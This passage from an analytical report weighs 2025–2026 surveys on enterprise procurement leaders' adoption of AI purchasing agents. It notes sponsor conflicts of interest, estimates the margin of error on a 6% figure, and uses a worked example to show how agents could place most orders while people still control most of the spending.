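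The public figures for these tools cover downloads, users, basket sizes and estimated spending. None measures how many orders an agent completed without a person accepting the purchase. Muse's 10 million downloads could have led to millions of such orders or to very few.

### What companies report

Survey results on companies' use of agents differ widely, partly because people use the word "agent" for different things. In July 2025, PYMNTS's *AWS Unveils AI Agent Marketplace as ‘One-Stop Shop’ for Enterprise Deployment* reported that only 15% of executives were considering deploying AI agents, and that finance chiefs worried about payment errors and fines. Two months later, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported on an ORO Labs survey of more than 200 procurement executives at large companies, in which 73% had already begun deploying them. Both figures date from 2025, so neither is a good guide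 to late 2026.

The most useful survey from 2026 is by the research firm Foundry, which conducted it for Zycus, a seller of procurement software. Jain (2026), who works in marketing at Zycus, describes it for the company in *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling*. Ardent Partners, another research firm, surveyed procurement leaders with sponsorship from ORO Labs and Fairmarkit, according to CPO Rising's *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1 (State of Procurement AI Series)* (2026). The consultancy AlixPartners has also published figures, but their date is unclear.

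| Survey | Who answered | Who has something to sell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, January and February 2026 | 240 senior procurement leaders | Zycus, procurement software | 82% are open to agents negotiating purchases, and 6% already use them for this |
| Ardent Partners, 2026 | 311 senior procurement leaders | ORO Labs and Fairmarkit, procurement software | 67% to 84% plan to deploy agents within 24 to 36 months |
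| AlixPartners | Chief procurement officers | AlixPartners, consulting | About 5% have fully deployed AI across procurement, and 60% are planning or piloting it |
| G2, June 2026 | 1,038 people involved in buying software | G2, which runs a software review site | 9% are comfortable with agents buying within approved limits |

The large percentages describe wishes and plans. In Foundry's survey, 6% of 240 is about 14 companies. If the sample were random, the 90% margin of error would be

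*1.645 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 240) ≈ 2.5 percentage points*,

so the true share would probably lie between 3.5% and 8.5%. Foundry included only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, or $750 million in North America, so the figure may well be lower among smaller ones. An agent that negotiates may also leave a person to sign the contract.

Zycus' *Procurement AI Report 2026* puts the share of companies with autonomous AI operations at 9%, which Jain says the full study treats as an upper bound rather than a verified count. Zycus, which sells software and has an obvious reason to make buyers feel behind, describes the other 91% as "still stuck in pilots". That doesn't fit its own finding that 71% are expanding their use of copilots, AI assistants that help staff with their work.

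The study is more convincing on what holds companies back. Half of the respondents named security and 47% named trust in AI's decisions, ahead of return on investment, integration and skills. Connecting an agent to the accounting system is a real problem, but these answers suggest it isn't what worries procurement leaders most. Zycus sells software for governing AI, so it benefits from these answers too, but AWS seems to see the market similarly. AWS is counting on stronger safeguards and lower prices to win over businesses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026).

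BCG, another consultancy, surveyed more than 200 technology and procurement leaders in 2026 and found that companies tend to see benefits in their own operations before they see any in dealings with suppliers. This is consistent with Gartner's finding on purchasing costs. Companies may therefore let agents fill in forms and chase documents for some time before letting them make purchases.

Business buyers look well ahead of consumers in using AI for buying advice, at 82% in G2's survey against 25.8% in PYMNTS's. The real gap is probably smaller, because G2 asked about two years instead of one and surveyed people whose work includes buying software. We can't yet fairly compare how willing each group is to let AI commit to a purchase, because the company figure of around 6% comes from a survey about something close to that, while the consumer data only counts app downloads.

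### Small purchases and large deals

Fitzgerald predicted that agents would take over more of the small purchases, while deals of seven figures or more would always involve a person. His employer, Vanta, works with AWS and would gain from a busier marketplace, but his forecast does little to promote full automation.

It also fits the error-rate formula, since small purchases can tolerate more mistakes. Suppose a company places these orders in a year:

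| Size of order | Number of orders | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9,000 | $450,000 |
| $5,000 | 990 | $4.95 million |
| $2 million | 10 | $20 million |

If agents take over all the $50 orders, they place 90% of the company's orders but spend less than 2% of its money. If they also take over the $5,000 orders, they place 99.9% of the orders but spend only about 21% of the money. It could therefore be true both that agents do nearly all of this company's buying, measured by number of orders, and that people still control most of it, measured by spending.

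Consumers will probably also limit agents to smaller purchases. Walmart's example limits of $50 to $200 would cover a week's groceries but not a sofa. If so, large companies are likely to have agents place a tenth of their orders before households do, because they place so many small orders and can check their agents' work. But a tenth of households may use agents before a tenth of companies do, because a person can install an assistant faster than a procurement department can.

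Fitzgerald's "always" may be hard to keep to, because a company can spend seven figures without signing a seven-figure deal. If its agents make 200,000 purchases of $5 from one data service in a year, it has spent $1 million without anyone deciding to. The company could add up its agents' purchases by vendor and bring in a person when the total reaches the amount at which a single contract would need approval. That person could also ask for a volume discount, which an agent making a $5 purchase would have no reason to do.
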